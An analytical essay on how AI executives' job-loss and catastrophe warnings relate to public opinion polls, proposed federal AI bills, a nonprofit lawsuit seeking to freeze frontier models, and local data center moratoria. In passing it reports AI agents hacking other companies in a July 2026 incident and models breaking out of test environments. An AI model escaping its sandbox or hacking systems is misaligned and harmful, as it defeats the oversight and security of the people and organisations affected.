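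Neither executive withdrew the forecast about the technology. Altman told the Sydney audience that OpenAI had been "roughly right" about the technology and "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects. Amodei's 90% is as radical as anything in the original warning. Whether it means more jobs or fewer depends on demand. If each worker becomes ten times as productive, an employer needs as many workers as before only if customers buy ten times as much. If they buy three times as much, 30% of the jobs remain. The economist Joshua Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, gives the example of a lawyer who can test a strategy in the hours once spent reviewing routine documents. The client gets a better service, but the firm may still need fewer lawyers.

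Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that Amodei now calls AI "a multiplier of jobs", which goes beyond Amodei's remarks in May about productivity. Both executives still predicted an equally large change, but had moved from stressing its harms towards stressing its benefits. Because they had not made their forecasts more modest, even a sharp fall in public concern afterwards would not have shown that modest framing reduces it.

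### Who blames what for the backlash

Some of the AI industry's supporters and some of its critics blame the warnings for the public backlash. The investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast in August 2026 that Amodei had fuelled the public's negative view of AI, and called for a more positive message (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). The economist Paul Krugman also thinks the industry largely created its own backlash. *Everyone agrees that you hate AI, but only Mark Cuban sees why* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarises his argument that executives predicted devastation to impress investors and frighten businesses into buying, and realised "only belatedly" that the public was listening too. But Krugman also blames employers and platforms that force people to use AI, and technology companies' loss of goodwill before ChatGPT existed.

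In *AI's big messaging pivot*, Noah Smith of the economics blog Noahpinion explains how a warning can cause resentment. Amodei treats AI progress as inevitable, and anyone who agrees will hear his forecast as an alarm. But Smith suspects that most people think society chooses whether to develop AI, so they will hear a threat from someone working "to make sure you are never gainfully employed again." Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) seems to answer this directly by stating "We are not seeking job displacement", but it adds that some displacement may be unavoidable.

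Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, blames the backlash against AI on negative press coverage, lingering anger at social media companies, and "doomers" who spread worst-case scenarios. He told the Wall Street Journal, in an article republished by To Vima, that people who keep discussing AI "from a fear perspective" will make the public afraid. This explanation is awkward for OpenAI, whose chief executive had predicted the end of whole classes of jobs. It also doesn't fit some opponents well. Sandy Bahr, who directs a Sierra Club chapter in Arizona, said nobody had called her a doomer before in her years of activism, according to the Miami Herald's *From Indiana to Idaho, a backlash against AI gathers momentum*.

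Amodei rejected Baker's charge in a post on August 15, 2026, parts of which Willison (2026) reproduced. Amodei wrote that the public's view of AI is "fundamentally a crisis of trust" with causes that go back decades, and that people now think it deceptive to say AI will cure cancer. "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer," he wrote. Until then, according to Ma, Amodei intends to be honest about the risks, arguing that this is "no worse than, and may in fact be better than" ignoring them. The argument agrees with Slovic's work on how hard it is to rebuild trust, but Amodei offered no evidence that honesty about the risks works as well as ignoring them, and he has an obvious interest in an explanation that clears AI executives of blame. A cure for cancer would also not help people who had lost their jobs to AI.

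Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has publicly disputed forecasts of job losses all along. "More jobs will be created," Huang said in January 2026, and Smith notes that Huang has harshly criticised executives who describe AI as a job-killer. Americans heard Huang's optimism alongside Amodei's warnings. His optimism did not prevent a backlash, though the backlash might have been worse without it.

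White House spokesperson Davis Ingle described the administration's policy as sustaining American dominance in AI. President Trump said that data centers "need some PR help", and in June told reporters he would meet AI executives to discuss "giving back something to the public", which he thought would make it "very popular", according to Fortune (2026).

The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky thinks better messaging would achieve little. In an essay that Lichtenberg describes, Kedrosky cites a survey of 24,000 adults in 30 countries, in which people almost everywhere viewed AI more favorably than Americans did. He attributes the difference to what happens to people who lose their jobs. Unemployed workers get roughly 67% of their previous wages in Norway, 66% in France and 60% in Germany, while Americans can lose their income and their family's health insurance together. Kedrosky adds that Americans'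 pessimism doesn't vary with education, party or media habits, as it would if they had simply heard the wrong message.

Weak worker protection could explain why Americans are more worried than Europeans, but not why Americans became more worried, because their protection was already weak when concern about AI was much lower. It also doesn't rule out an effect of the warnings, which could have raised concern in every group if they reached nearly everyone. Weak protection may have made the warnings more powerful, since a forecast of job loss should frighten people most where losing a job does the most harm.

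Layoffs may also have shaped public views of AI's effect on jobs. Meta dismissed nearly 8,000 people in the spring of 2026 while planning to spend at least $125 billion on AI, and Coinbase, Block, Pinterest and Shopify all connected restructurings to AI, according to Axios. The cuts were real, but executives chose whether to blame AI for them. Platformer's *Why the tech industry can't keep up with the AI backlash* describes "AI washing", in which chief executives attribute cuts to AI because they hope the stock market will reward them. So part of what the public takes as proof of AI's effect on jobs may be other executives' statements, which Amodei and Altman could not change by softening their own.

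### Did opinion follow the warnings?

Pollsters must repeat the same question to measure a change in opinion, and Our World in Data notes that long-running, comparable surveys about AI are rare. The table shows results from three pollsters that have repeated questions.

| Pollster | Answer | Earlier results | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 38% (Dec 2022), 52% (Aug 2023), 51% (Aug 2024), 50% (June 2025) | 52% (June 2026) |
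| Pew | AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% (Aug 2024) | 71% (June 2026) |
| Quinnipiac | AI will reduce job opportunities | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) |
| Quinnipiac | AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) |
| Bentley-Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) |

Figures from Pew Research Center (2026) give little support to the idea that Amodei's forecast made Americans more worried about AI in general. By far the largest rise in concern came between December 2022 and August 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT and nearly two years before the forecast. Earlier warnings may have contributed to that rise, such as Altman's statement to lawmakers in 2023 that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong". Pew's 2025 survey began twelve days after Amodei's interview appeared and found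 almost the same level of concern as the year before. After another year of warnings, the figure was two points higher, which could be sampling error. However, Pew's question can't detect increased worry among people who were already more concerned than excited.

Expectations of job loss did rise. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of Americans expecting fewer job opportunities rose by 14 percentage points in eleven months. The share who feared AI would make their own job obsolete rose from 21% to 30%, according to GovTech's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026). But most Americans already expected job losses in Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which came out six weeks before Amodei's forecast. Throughout the year to May 2026, a majority also expected job losses in YouGov's polling for CBS News (2026).

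Broader judgments of AI are harder to interpret because the trend depends on the starting year. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported Quinnipiac's 11-point rise as a sign that Americans were turning against AI. Bentley University and Gallup also found a clear rise between 2025 and 2026, but it only returned opinion to about where it had been in 2023.

Public concern did not fall after developers softened their warnings. Pew's latest survey took place about four weeks after Altman spoke in Sydney, and hundreds of people protested outside a meeting in North Carolina in September where Altman and Huang praised AI. This is a weak test of whether softer forecasts reduce concern, because Amodei was issuing warnings again by June and few Americans are likely to have noticed what Altman told a bank's conference in Australia. It also can't show whether concern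 stayed high because people are hard to "unscare", as Weinberg believed, or because the warnings had never affected it much.

Pew's average was stable, but age groups moved in opposite directions. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026, while the share among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 56% to 47%. Amodei's forecast was about entry-level jobs, so it would understandably worry young people most. But about half of the increase among young adults had already happened by mid-June 2025, less than three weeks after the interview. Young people were also having trouble finding work. Platformer cites payroll data from a team led by the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson, in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed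 to AI was shrinking by 3.8% a year. Their own job searches could therefore have made some young people worry about AI, even if they had never heard of Amodei.

The same difficulty affects every series in the table. Quinnipiac's measure of concern about job opportunities rose 14 points between its two polls. In that time, Amodei repeated the forecast, employers blamed layoffs on AI, electricity bills became a grievance and people gained more experience of the products. We can't tell from the polls how much each of these contributed to the rise, or whether the warnings contributed at all. More frequent polls would help only if the causes had varied at different times, and they mostly grew together.

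Quinnipiac University (2026) also asked how much AI currently affects people's daily lives. In both years, 21% answered "a lot", while the share who answered "not at all" rose slightly, from 14% to 17%. If these answers are accurate, growing personal experience of AI probably explains little of the increase in pessimism. The increase more likely comes from things people mostly hear about from others, including executives' forecasts and news of layoffs elsewhere.

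### Warnings as marketing or as a bid for rules

Altman's charge of "fear-based marketing" has some circumstantial support. VandeHei and Allen noted that Amodei gave the May 2025 interview after a day onstage promoting Anthropic's new models, including their ability to write code. An employer who hears that AI could do the work of half its junior staff may well want to buy it. Altman's accusation was also commercially useful to OpenAI. Smith observes that Anthropic had recently overtaken OpenAI in revenue and valuation, which gave OpenAI a reason to present itself as the company whose AI helps people do their jobs.

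A second accusation is that Anthropic wants rules that would hurt its competitors. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, says Amodei's strategy is "regulatory capture" by frightening the government into strict regulation that only Anthropic can easily meet. Amodei replied in August that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and favor smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or apply only to the most advanced models. This is a fairly good answer for start-ups, but it is less reassuring for a large competitor that would have to comply and might find it harder than Anthropic does.

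In the 2025 interview, Amodei answered the charge of hype by saying that skeptics should ask themselves "what if they're right?" The token tax is better evidence of sincerity, since Anthropic would have to pay it, and Amodei said it was not in his economic interest. But a tax on all AI companies would not put Anthropic at a disadvantage against its rivals, and proposing one costs nothing until a legislature takes it up. In June 2026 Amodei denied "trying to be a 'prophet of doom'" and said the warnings were meant to give policymakers and companies the best chance to adapt. The warnings could be sincere and still help to sell the product. If AI can do the work of many junior employees, an honest description of it will attract some employers and alarm some of their staff.

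### New evidence or concealment?

The softer statements of May 2026 raise the suspicion that developers were playing down job losses out of self-interest. Lichtenberg suggests that Amodei either changed his position because of new evidence or found his earlier language too damaging at a time when Anthropic was fighting a lawsuit against the Pentagon. Ma notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Reuters reported that OpenAI could seek a $1 trillion valuation, and that Altman gave no employment figures in Sydney.

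Some new evidence did support the retreat, however. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that AI had not significantly affected the American labor market. Unemployment was 4.2% in June, and it had not risen faster among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people automate with Claude than among other workers. But companies had slowed their hiring of young people in exposed occupations. McCrory did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within the next year.

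These figures justify only a partial retreat. Amodei's forecast allowed up to five years, until May 2030, so low unemployment after one year makes the fastest version less likely but is little evidence against the slowest. Altman's retreat was similarly partial. The Next Web's *Sam Altman says an AI jobs apocalypse is unlikely* reports that he still expected customer support work largely to disappear.

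A wish to hide its expectations from the public before a share sale is a poor explanation of Anthropic's behavior as a whole, because Amodei repeated the warning in June. Anthropic's prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential investors, listed the end of humanity and Amodei's reputation among the risks, according to an October headline in Fortune. Companies have to disclose serious risks to investors, though, so this is weaker evidence of openness than a voluntary statement would be. SpaceX, which also develops AI, warned in its prospectus that governments might restrict AI if people perceived it as "significantly disruptive to society", according to Axios' *How the AI backlash could cost investors*. Its lawyers evidently thought that public perceptions could lead to regulation, whatever had caused those perceptions.

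None of these polls measured how people interpreted the change of tone. Blue Rose found that two-thirds of Americans distrust assurances about jobs, which suggests that many would suspect a motive. They would have more reason to believe a developer that said beforehand what would change its mind, such as a specific level of employment among young workers by a set date, and then published the result either way. McCrory's research is the closest either company has come to this, but Anthropic paid for it and had reasons to welcome the result.

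## How lawmakers and litigants have used developers' warnings

Amodei has said the warnings were meant to help policymakers and companies adapt. Some policymakers did use them, though not always in ways he would have chosen. A senator who wants a new law, or a lawyer who wants a court order, can quote a developer as an expert against the developer's own industry, without waiting for the public to become alarmed.

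### The warnings of 2023

In May 2023, Altman warned senators that AI "can go quite wrong" and proposed a federal agency to license the most powerful models. Two weeks later, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that listed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a risk the world should work to reduce.

Congress never created the agency. In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies training the most powerful models to notify the government and share their safety test results. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025 and replaced it with one aimed at removing obstacles to AI development.

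Developers did not consistently support the kind of rules they had asked for. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety plans and a way to shut models down, and would have let the state sue over catastrophic harm. Musk backed the bill and Anthropic cautiously favored its amended version, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. By May 2025, Altman had dropped the support for licensing he expressed in his 2023 testimony, and he warned another Senate committee that making companies get approval before releasing a model would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

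### From transparency to a halt

States then passed narrower laws. California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws and one in Illinois as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. SB 53 requires the developers it covers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state, but it does not require them to get permission before releasing a model.

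Anthropic endorsed SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic both spoke in favor of the RAISE Act, although OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a political group that campaigned against the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores. These laws deal with the sort of catastrophe developers had warned about, but that doesn't show that the warnings led to the laws. Independent scientists had given similar warnings. The leading developers were also already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so the laws required fairly little of them.

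The federal proposals go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. In the table, these bills fall between the state laws and two attempts to stop AI development or construction.

| Instrument | Measure | Main requirement | Status in late 2026 |
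|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency duties | California, New York and Illinois laws | Safety frameworks and incident reports | Enacted |
| Outside testing | FRONTIER Act | Independent evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Proposed |
| Approval before release | MONITOR Act | A license for each advanced model | Proposed |
| Safety standards and liability | SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for what models do unprompted | Discussion draft |
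| Halt on construction | AI Data Center Moratorium Act | No new or upgraded AI data centers until Congress passes other laws | Proposed |
| Halt on development | Suit by four nonprofits | A court order against new advanced models | No ruling by mid-November |

The SAFE AI Act would also let a federal testing center limit how fast a developer's models improve. Hashim and colleagues say such a limit could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. They consider the bill the strongest of the three, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months. The White House has acted without Congress, giving developers of the most advanced models until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

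### A moratorium bill made of quotations

Of the proposals, the halt on data center construction relies most on developers' statements. Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* opens with sixteen findings, the part of a bill that explains why Congress should act. Almost all of them report what executives and scientists have said about AI. Only one, about a data center that Meta is building in Louisiana, mentions electricity. The House bill of the same name, by Ocasio-Cortez (2026), has the same findings.

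Six of the first ten findings, which appear under the heading of "catastrophic consequences", are about jobs. Sanders quotes Amodei's forecast with the qualifier "entry-level", which some news reports had dropped. The findings also cite a prediction by Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, that AI will fully automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. Only one finding gives a probability of extinction, a 10 to 20 percent estimate from Geoffrey Hinton, a scientist.

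Several of the supposed warnings were closer to boasts. Musk said that "working will be optional". Hassabis said the AI revolution would be ten times bigger and ten times faster than the industrial revolution. Larry Ellison, the co-founder of Oracle, said that under constant recording, citizens would "be on their best behavior". In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a litigant similarly quoted a 2018 remark by Google's Sundar Pichai that AI was more profound than electricity or fire, agreed with it, and concluded that developers have a duty to be cautious. So lawmakers can use executives' forecasts of radical change in a bill even when the executives name only the benefits. Modest claims would be harder to use, since few people would halt construction over small improvements in office software.

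Sanders also lists the net worth of five of the people in the findings, starting with Musk's $826.6 billion. This presents them both as experts on the technology and as people who should not be deciding its future, which was Khanna's objection too. The findings accurately record that Hassabis and Amodei both said in 2026 that they would support slowing down if others did as well, but the bill's halt on American construction would begin at once, whatever other countries did.

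The conditions for ending the halt have less to do with the forecasts. Congress would first have to pass laws that require federal approval of AI products before release, prevent job displacement and share AI's wealth with the public. New data centers could not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and nearby communities would need the power to reject them. The findings support the conditions about safety and jobs but offer almost no support for those about electricity bills, subsidies and local consent, which would have many supporters even if no executive had made a forecast.

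The sponsors of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act have argued from both forecasts and present harms. In March 2026, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office presented the bill as a "reasonable pause" for the safety of humanity in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. But Ocasio-Cortez's statement in *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) starts with sexually explicit deepfakes and immigration agents' surveillance of Americans. That suggests the forecasts were convenient evidence for a position the sponsors could have reached without them. The Associated Press judged in March, in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, that the bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber, although that was before Democrats won control of Congress in November.

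### Warnings as admissions in court

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). The nonprofits sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts order a business to stop unlawful or unfair practices. The practices they object to include developing superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*, 2026).

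Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, which involved hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents. The plaintiffs then endorse the developers' forecasts, writing, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." They quote Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly", Musk's remark about "summoning the demon", and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could destroy humanity.

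A developer's warning helps these plaintiffs more than the same warning from a professor would. Anthropic could hire its own expert to dispute the professor's estimate, but it would look odd disputing its chief executive's. Courts also generally accept a party's own statements as evidence against it, but might exclude an outsider's as hearsay. Above all, the warnings help show that the companies knew about the danger and continued anyway.

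But predicting harm isn't illegal, so the plaintiffs still have to persuade a judge that building these systems is an unlawful or unfair business practice. The incidents may help them do that more than the warnings do, because hacking is a crime. Without the incidents, the suit would rest much more heavily on executives' warnings about what might happen.

Softening its warnings later does little to protect a company from this use of its words. The complaint's starkest quotation is from 2015, the year Altman co-founded OpenAI, when he said AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". The plaintiffs could still use it eleven years later, even though Altman had by then spent part of 2026 reassuring people about jobs. Staying quiet in interviews wouldn't have been a complete defense either, because the plaintiffs also quote the risk disclosures in Anthropic's filing for its share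 sale, where the company warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

The nonprofits can use the developers' forecasts without trusting the developers. When dozens of technology companies published an open letter about the threats from AI, Public Citizen denounced their "hypocrisy" because the industry had spent years trying to block regulation, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants*. A litigant can accept a warning that ordinary listeners might discount, and treat the speaker's bad faith as a further reason for a court to step in.

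Companies can also face lawsuits for saying too little. Fortune (2026) reported that Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, alleging that the company marketed ChatGPT aggressively while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. Florida's case concerns harm to users, particularly children, so OpenAI could not have avoided it by speaking more modestly about superintelligence. Some plaintiffs object to caution. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a September antitrust suit alleging that the developers coordinated to slow AI down and may have harmed their paying subscribers. A third suit within the same six months accused OpenAI of refusing to stop.

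### Do warnings of catastrophe lead to narrower rules?

Warnings of catastrophe suit narrow rules in one respect, because an evaluator can test whether a model helps people build biological weapons, and a regulator can then block only that model. No equivalent test exists for unemployment. Thousands of separate products, each harmless by itself, might together replace most junior accountants, so a law against that outcome has to tax, compensate or slow down a whole industry. Both the moratorium bill, which contains many forecasts of job losses, and the state laws on catastrophic risk fit this pattern.

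The nonprofits' suit does not fit, because it uses warnings of catastrophe to demand a complete freeze. Sanders has also pushed to make the most advanced AI illegal. Two of the four plaintiffs, Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, had recently asked for something milder. Both signed a September 2026 letter to the Senate, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), that called for binding safety standards and independent audits. The letter cited AI incidents and whistleblowers but not executives' forecasts. Two months later, worried about the same danger, both groups asked a court to stop development. They may have given up on Congress. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), published the day after the letter, reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

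People's beliefs about whether AI can be controlled probably matter more than the type of harm. Someone who thinks developers could make their models safe under supervision has a reason to ask for it. The nonprofits argue that no reliable method of control exists. If they are right, testing and licensing would document the danger without reducing it. Their argument relies less on developers' forecasts than on developers' admissions that they do not fully understand their current systems.

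### Did candor improve the rules or arm opponents?

Developers' clearest influence on legislation came in September 2026. On September 12, Amodei published an essay calling for companies to slow the development of their most advanced models, and Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed it within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). That afternoon, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker posted that if the biggest developers all agreed they should slow down, "they should", and demanded federal action (lamplighter, 2026, *AI Leaders Endorse Slowdown in Their Risky Technology*).

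The next day, Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that experts and executives were warning of serious threats and that "We must heed their call". Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act less than three months later. This link from a developer's statement to a bill is unusually direct and does not depend on an opinion poll.

Lawmakers seem to have taken up the developers' remedies along with their warnings. One form of oversight discussed that weekend was to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. Schiff called independent monitors within companies one of the most promising suggestions, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators there. The Act's limits on the growth of AI capabilities also resemble Amodei's call to "pace" development. When developers describe a danger without proposing a remedy, they leave that choice to others,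 who may prefer a moratorium.

However, Schiff also wrote that he had heard about the "existential threat to humankind for years". If forecasts alone were enough to produce a bill, MONITOR should have appeared sooner. Three other things came between the earlier warnings and the bill: the July hacking incident, the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned of a threat to humanity, and a midterm election in which, as Berkowitz observes, legislators saw "points to be won by cracking down." Public opinion therefore played a background role in this case too.

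The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act made their case without developers' forecasts. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs points to models that broke out of test environments and hacked other companies. Representative Don Beyer mentions recent incidents and "warnings from experts", and nobody quotes an executive. The act is the strongest of the three bills, and it could probably have been proposed even if developers had been much less candid, as long as the incidents still came to light.

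Developers may also have been reacting to the threat of regulation when they called for a slowdown. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. David Sacks, repeating the charge of regulatory capture, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government.

The change in federal proposals during 2026 somewhat supports the idea that candor improved the rules. A June draft by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In mid-September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that combined a power to block unsafe models with an override of state laws. By December, none of the three leading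 bills would override stronger state laws. The developers' change of position in September may have helped, but the incidents and the election could explain the shift just as well.

Some of Anthropic's own lobbying would have limited regulation. In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that the company had circulated in Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the draft would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. SB 53 uses the same two figures to define the risks that a company must plan for and disclose, whereas Anthropic's draft used them to limit when the government could intervene.

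*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it already was. On this bill, the company that had warned most insistently of catastrophe was asking for less regulation than the people who had taken its warnings seriously. Anthropic said the bill contained sensible policies that it had advocated openly since June, but it promised revisions after the criticism, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

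## Data center moratoria and whether views of AI drive them

Cities and counties were already halting data centers while Congress debated. The national moratorium bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez consists largely of executives' forecasts, but local officials have tended to talk about electricity, water and land use. If those are residents' only concerns, AI developers would have faced most of the moratoria even if they had called AI an ordinary tool. But the forecasts may have helped cause the moratoria if residents oppose data centers because they fear AI.

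### What the moratoria stop

A local moratorium usually stops a city, county or township from accepting or approving applications for a certain kind of building. Most last six to twelve months, while officials study the effects and write permanent rules. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026) surveys American moratoria on data centers, renewable energy and battery storage. It found a handful on cryptocurrency mining in Washington state in 2018 and almost no others through 2023. The numbers rose quickly in 2025 and early 2026, as proposals for large data centers reached communities that had no zoning rules for them.

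Counts of data center moratoria vary widely. The Bipartisan Policy Center identified 54 local moratoria in late July 2026, according to Duane Morris' *Local Governments Push Back Against Data Center Development*. In October, the research firm SemiAnalysis counted more than 300, while ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) reported nearly 500. Local governments passed more moratoria between July and October, but the two October totals must differ mainly because of counting methods, and the larger one includes outright bans.

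States have moved more slowly. By June 2, lawmakers in 14 states had introduced bills to ban data center development, according to Washington Examiner's *Here are the states and cities pushing back against data centers*. Many people expected Maine to act first. In April, Axios' *These states don't want data centers in their backyards* (2026) quoted the chief economist of a builders' trade group, who called Maine "the canary in the coal mine" and predicted that many states would follow. But Maine's bill had not led to a statewide moratorium by July, when New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, issued an executive order. McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* describes New York as the first state to halt new "hyperscale" data centers, the very large kind that cloud and AI companies use. Texas then paused new data centers while its grid operator conducted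 an audit.

The table shows how much these measures differ in scope and length.

| Place | What stops | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| New York | New hyperscale data centers | One year, under the bill that legislators passed in June |
| Texas | New data centers' connections to the grid | The audit ends |
| Edmond, Oklahoma | Applications to rezone land for data centers, or to build or expand them | June 30, 2027 |
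| Montgomery County | New data centers that use at least 25 megawatts | The county finishes writing long-term rules |
| Monterey Park, California | All data centers | Permanent ban |

Other state bills would pause construction for longer. Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* lists a Vermont bill that would stop construction of AI data centers until 2030 and a Pennsylvania bill that would halt "high impact" ones for three years, but neither had moved past introduction. Pennsylvania instead enacted a requirement that companies pay for their own energy infrastructure, meet environmental standards and get the local government's consent before the state issues a permit. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported in August that governors hesitated to copy New York, but by then most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction.

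Voters have supported restrictions almost everywhere they have had the chance. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) cites Ballotpedia, a website that tracks American elections, which counted at least 50 local ballot measures on data centers in 13 states during 2026, most of them on November 3. Voters had decided 47 of the 50 by the next day, and in 46 cases they either approved restrictions or rejected a proposal that would have encouraged development. In Monterey Park, more than 86% voted for the city's data center ban in June. These results show how strong the opposition is in places where someone organised a vote, which are probably more hostile to data centers than the average town.

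Data center construction has continued to grow. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports on SemiAnalysis' audit of individual projects. Areas with moratoria contain about 21 gigawatts of planned data center capacity (a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor). Only three projects, totaling about 2.3 gigawatts, or 11% of that capacity, are likely to be delayed. SemiAnalysis expects 38 gigawatts to start operating across the country in 2027. Most moratoria don't cover the project's site, begin after the project has its permit, or end before they could affect its schedule. The audit excludes the Texas pause, which could matter more than all the local moratoria together.

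Opposition also stops projects without a moratorium, for example when a council refuses to rezone a field. Spotlight PA (2026) reported that opponents delayed or stopped at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion in total, from January to March 2026. But residents don't cause every delay. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, traced one widely repeated claim about cancellations to an article about the industry's dependence on Chinese electrical parts.

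Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes some governments now passing moratoria before anyone has proposed a data center, which is one reason moratoria delay so little. Residents of those places must be acting on what they have heard about data centers elsewhere or about AI, since they haven't experienced noise or construction traffic from a local data center.

### Evidence that people object to the buildings

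*Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* provides the strongest evidence that opposition to data centers can grow without a change in opinion about AI. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed American adults in February and March 2026 and again between June 16 and July 19. Opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years went from 42% to 39%, which could be sampling error. In both surveys, about two-thirds said that the government had done too little to regulate AI. Opposition to data centers rose even though Altman and Amodei had softened their forecasts of job losses in May, between the two surveys.

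In the summer survey of 1,320 people, 54% of those who had not used AI in the past month expected it to affect the country negatively, compared with 29% of those who had used it many times or almost every day. The two groups differed much less on data centers, with 64% of non-users and 60% of heavy users opposed to a local one. The gap should have been much larger if views of AI drove the opposition. Age may hide part of a real difference, because adults under 30 were the most opposed age group (70%), and a large number of them among the heavy users would raise the heavy users' figure.

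Opponents' stated reasons also concern data centers' local effects more than AI itself. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (2026) found in March that 71% of Americans opposed an AI data center in their area, while 53% opposed a nuclear power plant. When Gallup asked people in April to explain their opinion in their own words, The Washington Times (2026) reported that 50% of opponents mentioned local resources, 22% quality of life, 20% their living costs and 16% pollution. Only 14% expressed general negative views of AI.

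The blogger Andy Masley uses these answers to make the fullest argument that AI matters to a minority of opponents but does not drive the backlash. Gallup's second category, for specific concerns about AI, contained 13% of opponents. The total share who mentioned AI was therefore between 14%, if everyone in this category was also in the larger one, and 27%, if nobody was in both. That leaves about three-quarters or more who did not mention it. When a Fox News poll in July asked voters for their primary reason, they again mostly chose the immediate effects of the buildings.

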